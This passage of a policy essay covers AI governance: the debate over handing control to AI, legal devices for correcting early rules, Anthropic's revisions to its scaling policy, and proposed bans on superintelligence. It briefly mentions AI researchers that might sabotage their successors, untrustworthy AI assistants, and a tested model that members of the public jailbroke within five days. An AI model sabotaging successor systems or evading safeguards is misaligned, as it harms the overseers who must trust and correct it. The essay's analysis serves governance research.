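Some people in the industry expect humans to hand over control to AI, though they don't want this to happen. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone building AI at a large company who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other possibility once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Ball calls the belief that AI will end up running companies and governments the "silent consensus", because the people who share it think it inevitable, though not necessarily good.

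Executives at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over that future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

Ball, who works for Altman's company, also rejects the idea. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that those who hold it had overestimated how quickly AI would displace people. Five or ten years ago, he said, they would have expected systems as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism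 might have to be abandoned.

Mills presented Amodei as sympathetic to handing over some decisions to AI. Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will", but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

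Critics doubt the denial because of what Amodei said earlier. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to read Amodei's writings as supporting a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. In February, Amodei said that when lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This is compatible with his denial, since someone can want AI to make a surgeon's decisions but not to make laws. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to classify. He described, only as a possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

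Both sides publicly reject government by AI, but giving AI a long series of tasks can add up to letting it govern. If officials let AI assess benefit claims, then draft the budget, then recommend which laws to change, they may hand over power without ever deciding to. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could voluntarily give up influence in small steps like these, under pressure from competitors who had already done so. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A legislature in that position could still vote, but it would have little basis for rejecting what its AI advisers recommended.

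### When is it safe to wait?

Postponing a binding decision is safe if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, the people who decide later are better informed, and they have at least as much right to decide as today's governments. An aligned superintelligence might be extremely well informed, but nobody would have elected it, and people who regretted giving it power might be unable to take the power back.

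The division of star systems comes close to meeting all three conditions. No one is about to settle another star, and later governments should know much more about what is there and how to use it. The main risks are that somebody launches probes first or that a small group controls the later decision. A temporary agreement on probes would reduce the first risk, and limits on using AI to seize power would reduce the second.

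The legal details of living with superintelligent agents should also wait, because legislators today would mostly be guessing about what the agents will be like. But companies might put these agents in charge of banks or power grids before the law is ready, and removing them could then be very hard. A government could leave the agents' eventual legal status open while requiring that people be able to shut them down.

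Limits on AI building its own successors are much harder to postpone safely. Later governments would probably know more about where the limits should be. But in the meantime, AI could advance faster than people could control it, and no later law could reverse that. Until a government acts, each company decides how much of the work to give to its AI, and can change that decision with every new model.

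## Can an early rule be kept open to correction?

A government that can't safely postpone a decision may still be able to make one that its successors can correct. It can leave part of the question to a later legislature, set a date on which the rule expires, order a review, let an agency update the definitions, make a duty depend on a future event, or write the rule's purpose into its text. These devices address different mistakes, and most of them also give those bound by the rule a chance to escape it.

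### Leaving part of the question to later law

This problem is acute for people who draft constitutions, because they write for generations they will never meet. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, explain many of the drafters' choices by two kinds of cost. Decision cost is the time, effort and bargaining it takes to reach a decision. It rises when the parties hide what they would accept, hold out for better terms, distrust each other or face a deadline. Error cost is the harm a wrong decision does, and it rises when drafters know little about the consequences or society is changing fast. In the 1990s, for example, Taiwan's main opposition party pushed for limits on the president's power because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections, but in 2000 it won the presidency and had to govern under those limits.

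A "by law" clause names a subject in the constitution and leaves the details to later legislation. This can make agreement easier, because people who disagree about the details can often agree that there should be a rule. It can also make mistakes easier to fix, because a later legislature can correct its own statute by an ordinary majority. Ginsburg and Dixon searched 981 national constitutions for such clauses on 120 issues and found at least one in 579 of the constitutions (59%). Drafters often left numbers such as legislators' pay and judges' retirement ages to later law, because inflation and longer lives eventually make any fixed figure wrong. A compute threshold also goes out of date, but much faster.

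South Africa's 1996 constitution is one of their successful cases. It requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its resources, to help citizens gain equitable access to land. The drafters left the design of land reform to parliament and ministers, partly because they feared that a bad programme would damage the country's food supply and exports. The government later shifted its grants from poor individual landholders towards larger groups and black farming entrepreneurs, without needing to amend the constitution. Many supporters of land reform criticised the shift, so the case is stronger evidence that deferral made the policy easy to change than that it improved the policy.

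Iraq's drafters, working to a deadline pressed on them by the United States, left the sharing of oil revenue and much of the electoral system to future legislators. Parliament did not pass a basic election law until 2009. It still had no national oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote, and the Kurdish region claimed the authority to pass its own. Elections came to decide who would write these rules as well as who would govern, which may be one reason Iraqi politicians took nine months to form a government after the 2010 election.

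Australia's drafters avoided this kind of gap by writing temporary rules for federal elections, which applied until parliament replaced them. Parliament replaced one set after a year and another after 17 years, and the delay had no practical consequences. An AI statute could do the same with a threshold that stays in force until an agency sets a better one.

Constitutions that leave more to later law also tend to last longer. Ginsburg and Dixon found that each additional clause leaving a question to later law was associated with about a 5% lower risk of replacement, after controlling for differences such as wealth and democracy. But drafters may be more willing to leave questions open in countries where people already trust the legislature, so the clauses may not be why these constitutions last longer.

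### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Romano and Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, recommend such clauses for the hurried, rarely revised laws that follow financial crises. They compare sunsetting to evolution, because lawmakers would rework old provisions, much as mutation and recombination rework genes, instead of simply keeping or discarding them. The comparison is loose, because natural selection acts on many variants at once and a country usually has one banking law.

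*How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis*, in The Regulatory Review, describes Romano's design for a law that would expire after five or six years. The original text would set the criteria for judging the law. Congress and the president would appoint a panel of independent experts to recommend repeal, replacement or renewal, and Congress would have to vote on the recommendation. The panel and the compulsory vote are meant to prevent Congress from renewing the law out of habit. Five years would be a long time for AI, though. An AI law passed in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, would only now be coming up for its first review.

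Congress has renewed expiring laws both by habit and after real argument, and it did both with the USA PATRIOT Act. It passed the Act in October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It gave the other two, on wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and on access to business records, a new expiry date, then postponed that date four times between 2009 and 2011.

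In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using the business-records provision to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. When the provision next came up for renewal, in June 2015, it lapsed briefly, and Congress restored it only with a ban on bulk collection. In March 2020 both provisions expired because the House and the Senate could not agree on a renewal.

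The early renewals look much more like habit than the 2015 vote does. The expiry date had been there all along, but by 2015 the public had learned what the government was doing. A sunset clause forces a vote without giving legislators any new information to base it on. An AI law with an expiry date would therefore also need reporting duties, or the legislators renewing it might know little more than those who passed it.

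A sunset clause also helps a rule's opponents, since they only have to block its renewal. The PATRIOT Act's sunset clauses helped critics of government surveillance, but a sunset clause in a law restricting AI companies would help those companies, which might be far richer by the expiry date than when the law passed.

People who agree to an expiry date are partly betting on who will hold power when it comes. The US Constitution did not let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. Some historians think southern delegates accepted this time limit because they expected settlers to move southwest and give the South control of Congress by then. The settlers went northwest instead, and Congress banned the imports as soon as it could. If rivals put an expiry date on an agreement to share the power from superintelligence, whichever rival was ahead would have good reason to wait for the date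 and then refuse to renew.

### Reviews, definitions, triggers and purposes

A rule with a required review stays in force unless somebody acts on the findings. This suits a rule whose stand-in measure may drift away from its purpose, because officials have to check whether the rule still works. But *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that although such reviews often work well in other countries, American agencies often treat them as a formality.

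A review can also come too early or too late. Iraq's constitution called for a committee to propose amendments within four months, when the factions were still as divided as they had been during the drafting. Forming the committee alone took nearly a year. If the review comes late, people may have grown attached to a rule they once fought over. Canadians argued fiercely in 1982 about a clause that lets legislatures override some constitutional rights, but when the prime minister proposed restricting its use in 2006, he got little support.

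Promising to review a decision later can make agreement easier, even if the review changes nothing. The drafters of Brazil's 1988 constitution were split between a presidential and a parliamentary system. Supporters of a presidency won over some opponents by promising to reconsider the question after five years. When the question went to voters in 1993, they kept the presidency.

Agencies can correct an outdated number or definition much faster than a legislature can. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just outside the limits and kept selling them there. A year later the department extended the restrictions to the redesigned chips, and the new rule took effect less than a week after it was announced. The department waived the public comment period and 30-day wait that American regulations ordinarily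 require. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned their chips around the new limits, she would control those chips "the very next day".

An agency can loosen a definition just as quickly, and it usually can't change what the legislature told it to define. The EU's AI Office has a good deal of discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing a systemic risk, but the AI Act attaches the duties to models, not to the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock point out that this has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear whether a modified model is a new one with its own duties.

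If-then rules deal with uncertainty about timing, but they fail if the trigger is badly worded or if the party that would have the duty also decides whether the trigger has been met.

A statement of purpose helps when a rule's wording is ambiguous. Legislators can tell judges to read every provision in light of that purpose, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that even judges who normally stick to the text would then have to do so. The statement also reminds officials that a number such as a compute threshold is only a proxy for danger. However, there is little evidence on how well statements of purpose work. One would have helped little with the Audio Home Recording Act, because the text explicitly excluded hard drives and the two industries wanted different things from the law.

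### Anthropic's changing safety policy

All these devices are meant to loosen rules that would otherwise be too hard to change, but AI companies' own safety frameworks are too easy to change. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* it was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. The policy consisted largely of if-then rules that required stronger safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability.

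The company has since issued eight revisions. It gives its reasons in a changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The most important changes were these:

| Date | Dropped or loosened | Added | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing every three months (now six); a fixed sixfold safety margin in tests | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent testing left too little time to test well, and nobody could measure the margin reliably |
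| March 2025 | A promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Protection against sophisticated insiders under one security standard | Nothing | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks that the standard addresses |
| February 2026 | The promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever competitors do | Public safety goals and regular risk reports | If careful companies paused alone, careless ones would set the pace |
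| July 2026 | Access for all regular staff to complete risk reports (now at least 200 employees) | A duty to disclose when public reports leave something out | Some information is too sensitive for a fast-growing company to share so widely |

### Corrections and escapes

The changes in October 2024 followed a review of the policy's first year. In its notes on the revisions, Anthropic (2026) lists several failures to follow the policy to the letter: it had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and in one area had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the margin. Removing the margin looks like a real correction, since a margin that nobody can measure gives false comfort. The longer interval is harder to judge. Better tests every six months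 may well reveal more than rushed ones every three, but a three-day delay was hardly a reason to double the interval, especially while models were improving quickly.

The change in May 2025 came eight days before Anthropic first applied the security standard to a released model. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to trick a model's safeguards than to steal the model. That may be right. But the stricter standard was about to apply, so outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic made the change because of this argument or because of the deadline.

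The February 2026 rewrite went much further. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model past a danger threshold only with the required safeguards in place. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the second alone. The company had changed its mind about strategy without having found that the dangers were smaller. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful companies paused while careless ones went ahead, had "not yet arisen".

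If Anthropic is right about that situation, the old promise was a mistake and the rewrite corrected it. The rewrite also removed the constraint exactly when keeping it would have hurt the company most. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it won't follow, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. OpenAI had already written into its framework in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

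Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about models that could automate its research. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such models has strong safety measures, it will match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably what worries people most. The new version does limit how the company decides. For example, if the company justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other companies already impose, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the report.

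Anthropic has also had trouble with one of its triggers, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, and reworded it twice in the five months after the February rewrite. In the current version, one way to reach the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 (threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms), a year at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

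The July revision added that the threshold is not met if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. This is a sensible correction if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but a bad one if the aim is to notice when a company has come to depend on AI researchers that might sabotage their successors. Although Anthropic covers that danger under a separate threshold, the example shows why it is hard to tell whether a revision corrects a rule or gives the company a way out of it unless the rule states its aim.

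Anthropic has remained as cautious in some respects under its looser policy. It publishes its safety goals with target dates and keeps the original wording of those it has completed or substantially changed, so that readers can compare them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

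Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. No law required the pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, it can end the pause whenever it chooses, so competitors and governments can't count on the pause when deciding how to respond.

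### Binding a party that has become powerful

A rule that a company can easily correct is also one that it can easily abandon, and it will give reasons in either case. Some made-up numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a rule has a 70% chance of fitting, and is worth 100 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. If nobody can change it, it is worth 70 on average. If the company can change it alone, suppose it repairs an ill-fitting rule 80% of the time but abandons a fitting one with probability *a*. The rule is then worth

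70(1 − a) + 24,

which is better than 70 only if *a* is below about 34%. A small company that depends on its reputation might stay below that figure. One that was about to pull far ahead of its rivals might not.

Now suppose *a* is 60%, so that a rule the company controls is worth only 52, and an independent body must approve every change. If the body blocks 80% of attempts to abandon a good rule but also mistakenly blocks 30% of useful repairs, the rule is worth about 78, which is more than a rule nobody can change. If it blocks half of each, the rule is worth 61, which is less. Requiring approval is therefore better than forbidding all changes only if the body can tell useful repairs from attempts to abandon a good rule.

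They could do this more easily if the law fixed the aim and left the measure open. Constitutions often treat voting this way. Ginsburg and Dixon examined 81 clauses on who may vote, and 64 of them put some limit on what later legislators could decide. Haiti's constitution of 1950 let the legislature regulate voting but required it to keep extending the vote to women, who could meanwhile vote in local elections. China's constitution of 1978 gave the vote to every citizen over 18 but allowed exceptions by law, which left the aim itself open.

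An AI statute could similarly require developers to show that a model won't give novices substantial help with biological weapons, while an agency decides which tests count. Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe and no longer lists specific controls for future models. The company admits that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and says third parties should ideally judge. If a developer judges its own argument, it can meet a fixed aim by lowering its standard of proof.

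Another partial answer is to require the consent of the people a rule protects before changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust must agree to the choice of outside reviewers, but it has no veto over the policy, and the public has no formal say. A law could let companies tighten their commitments freely but require a regulator's approval to loosen them.

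Loosening a rule is sometimes a real correction. American officials raised the limit on supercomputer exports because ordinary computers had become faster, and a body whose only job was to prevent loosening might have refused. It is also unclear who could consent on behalf of everyone a superintelligent system might harm, most of whom would live in other countries.

A waiting period would be simpler. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. If a company had to announce any loosening six months ahead, it could not drop a safeguard the week before it was due to apply, and outsiders would have time to object. But if a rule turned out to be badly wrong, the company would have to follow it for another six months. An exception for emergencies would reduce this problem, but a company in a race might declare emergencies too readily.

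None of this works unless somebody can still enforce the rule. A regulator's veto has little effect on a company that can ignore the regulator, and a country's veto over treaty changes has little effect once the other side no longer needs or fears that country.

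## Does the objection count against a ban on building superintelligence?

A ban on superintelligence would be an early rule covering the whole world, and governments would adopt it mainly because of what they don't know. This leaves it clearly open to the knowledge objection. But supporters of a ban draw the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. They argue that nobody should build superintelligence yet because nobody knows how to build it safely.

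### Three proposals

The most detailed plan comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. In November 2025 the team published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Countries that joined would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction develop it. Since nobody knows how close is too close, they would also have to stop work that brought it much nearer. The main limits are:

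- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Any training above 10^22 operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Owners must keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
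- An international technical body may monitor or prohibit research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would improve AI chips.

People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety tests. The chip limit reinforces the training limits. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, but two years to reach 10^24.

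Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, interview AI researchers and visit suspicious sites within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. An executive council would have to approve that decision. At first, its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would therefore also rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers. Members could impose sanctions on anyone inside or outside the agreement who tried to build superintelligence, and as a last resort could attack the facilities.

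The two council members would have to agree on any amendment. The head of the technical body could change the numerical limits at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would hold a review conference every three years. The treaty has no end date, and a country could leave with 12 months' notice, but only if it gave up or disabled its large chip clusters.

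The draft has no article on when the halt should end. In a later conference paper with the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft, suggest possible conditions for ending it. These include several years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single development project under international monitoring. They think the halt might last for decades.

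The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on building superintelligence at least until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on October 22, 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or which country's public would have to approve. Both conditions are minimums, so governments could keep the ban even after both were met.

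UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the third proposal on November 30, 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, based on four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts check their work, and the public can be confident that AI does good. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

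### What "always" adds

MIRI's draft and the Statement treat a ban as something people might one day lift, but Burnham's principle is permanent. It would permit superintelligence if people could control it, but nobody can yet show that they could. Britain's AI Security Institute thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that took the principle literally would therefore have to forbid superintelligence for now.

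Even if researchers solved that problem, Burnham's principle would stop people from handing authority to an AI, however good their reasons for trusting it. A temporary ban lets later generations decide whether to do so, but the principle rules it out for them because it applies "always". So although Burnham did not ask for a ban, his is the only one of the three proposals that settles something about life with superintelligence.

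A good defence of "always" is that people who give up control may never get it back. But much depends on what counts as control. People can decide with little foresight that AI may never govern, whereas requiring that a person be able to overrule every machine decision would assume that human intervention always makes things safer, which may already be false of some emergency systems.

### Does a ban keep the choice open?

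Supporters can argue that a ban requires less knowledge of superintelligence than almost any other early rule. Lawmakers can pass one without deciding how people should share the wealth, what rights AI systems should have or which decisions machines should make. Arrow and Fisher reason the same way about building in a valley. A government that halts development by mistake can let it resume later, but it may never be able to undo the mistake of letting a company build an uncontrollable system.

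This works only if governments lift the ban once it has served its purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most of their provisions on termination deal with a country that wants to leave before the agreement has achieved its goal.

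Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues unless the United States and China both agree to relax it, and either might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, so China might prefer not to restart a race it had been losing. Companies with powerful models from before the treaty could keep selling them, and no newcomer could legally train an equal, but these companies couldn't train their own next models either, so their interests would be mixed. Inspectors would have a reason to keep the ban because their jobs would depend on it. Finke adds that if relaxing the limits depended on a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

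Treaties of unlimited duration can also end too early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after 30 years and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after 32. It did not leave either one because the missiles had become harmless. A ban on superintelligence might also collapse over a diplomatic dispute before anyone had made the technology safe.

Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. By the end of that term, the organisation could also see how the restrictions had affected safety research. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke's limit would be easier to tolerate than MIRI's halt, because it caps only the computation used in training and lets AI improve in other ways.

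The larger difference is that MIRI's halt stays in force if the parties disagree, while Finke's limit eventually lapses unless they agree to keep it. Someone who fears an unsafe system more than a needless delay should prefer MIRI's default, but has to accept a greater risk that the halt will continue after the reasons for it are gone.

A ban can preserve the choice of whether to build superintelligence, but even a ban that ended on time could change who builds it and how suddenly it arrives. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, worries that an international halt could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or let authoritarian states gain ground. He also worries that progress built up during the halt might arrive all at once, before society had adapted to it.

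### What exactly would governments ban?

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This describes what the drafters fear, but no inspector could safely test for it. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That is easier to test, but only once someone has built the system. The two definitions also cover different systems. An AI that was brilliant at biology but mediocre at law might be able to kill everyone, which would meet MIRI's definition but not the Institute's.

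An international protocol on blinding lasers bans weapons specifically designed to blind people. Defining the banned weapons by their purpose works because designers know what they are designing, but engineers might create superintelligence without meaning to.

The drafters deal with this by adding a presumption that a developer who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The definition by outcome then serves as a statement of purpose, and the ban is enforced through the numerical limits on training. The drafters would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

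So the ban depends on compute thresholds, which go out of date here as they do elsewhere. The limit of 10^24 operations was slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, 10^24 operations would now achieve roughly what 4 × 10^24 achieved then, so the ban would already allow a new model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.

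MIRI's draft is much better prepared for this than SB 1047 was, since officials could lower the limit in a day. The draft also restricts research, with the aim of stopping methods from improving. If those restrictions failed completely, the chip limit would also have to fall by two-thirds each year. After four years it would be down from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so by then inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

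The research restrictions therefore have to work, but they are the hardest part to word. They cover training methods that would significantly increase a model's abilities "toward superintelligent performance", which again raises the problem of defining prohibited research by its outcome. Members could not fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited categories, so defining those categories too broadly could stop a good deal of harmless computer science.

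Another assumption no longer holds. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, the AI Security Institute wrote that companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Scher and colleagues accept that once a system can do a substantial part of AI research, governments must control how people use AI as well as how they train it. That would require much more intrusive monitoring.

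The draft may thus need a major amendment only 13 months after MIRI published it. This supports the knowledge objection, because the drafters relied on a situation that did not last, but it also supports their warning that a halt would become harder to enforce the longer governments waited.

A ban can work with only a vague idea of superintelligence if its limits are set far below anything that might qualify. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because they think a limit that is too high could be disastrous. But lower limits also forbid more harmless work.

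### Could anyone learn enough to lift it?

If governments had adopted the draft in November 2025, many of the mathematical problems AI solved in 2026 would probably still be open. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt gives up benefits. The exceptions for specialised AI would preserve some of those benefits, particularly in medicine, but some people would die of diseases that a more capable general system might have helped to cure.

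The knowledge needed to end the halt might come only from building AI. Carlsmith points out that a halt is meant to buy time for alignment research, but that shutting down nearly all AI development may not allow for that research. He puts much of his hope in AI systems that do the research, because human researchers are too few and too slow.

Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and might not be trustworthy. More capable systems would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to create. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race ahead and rely on AI to solve the problem in time. It is weaker against a slow, supervised programme that trains slightly better research assistants and checks each one. Their own draft could permit such a programme as an exception.

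Researchers would also have plenty to study without building anything larger. The experiment with insecure code, for example, used an existing model, and the extra training would almost certainly have fallen far below MIRI's limits. But the experts who lifted the ban would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, so any "broad scientific consensus" about a machine that nobody had built would still be a forecast.

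Tests can also make a system seem safer than it is. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without anyone getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Wider use exposed the weakness, which supports the view that people learn by releasing technology. With superintelligence, though, the first five days of public use might cause the harm that the test was supposed to prevent.

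Finke also doubts that governments would simply accept an expert council's verdict. They might be more or less cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI.

### Risk and learning

A simple example shows how the case for a halt depends on these assumptions. Say that safe superintelligence is worth 100 now or 90 after a long halt, that a world which never builds it is worth 20, and that extinction is worth 0. Let *r* be the risk of extinction if people build superintelligence after the halt, and *s* the chance that the halt never ends. A halt is then worth

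90(1 − r)(1 − s) + 20s.

| Risk if built now | Risk after a halt | Value of building now | Value of a halt that is sure to end | A halt is better if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50 | 81 | 51% |
| 20% | 5% | 80 | 85.5 | 8% |
| 10% | 2% | 90 | 88.2 | never |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 45 | never |

If the risk is high and research can greatly reduce it, a halt is worthwhile even with about an even chance that it becomes permanent. If the risk is lower, even a modest chance of permanence is enough to make a halt not worthwhile. If people learn nothing during a halt, it only delays the same risk.

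Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should justify a halt, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on far smaller risks. In the table, a 10% risk does not justify a halt, but only because delay loses a tenth of the benefits. If delay lost none of the benefits, a halt would be better as long as *s* was below about 10%. The value of 20 for a world without superintelligence is just as open to dispute. Somebody who put it at 60 would rather never build superintelligence than accept a 50% risk.

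The example assumes that everyone obeys the ban. Carlsmith thinks this may be less far-fetched than people suppose. In one of his illustrations, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of extinction, and letting its rival get there first raises the risk to 60%. If both hold back, the risk is 10%. Each country therefore has a reason to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or waiting. This situation is easier to stabilise than an ordinary arms race, where each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other does. But stability requires both governments to believe in the danger, because one that thought the risk was negligible would race regardless.

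Carlsmith concludes that governments should at least become able to halt AI development if stronger evidence shows that they must. They could prepare by tracking chips and working out how to verify a treaty. MIRI also describes a gradual path like this, which begins with the United States and China tracking AI hardware and sharing limited information.

But a note to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against measures that merely keep a later shutdown possible. The drafters consider the situation already out of hand, and are not confident that it will become much clearer before it is too late. If they are right, a government able to order a shutdown would still be waiting for evidence when it needed to order one. If clear evidence does come in time, a ban today would give up benefits that a later one could have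 kept.
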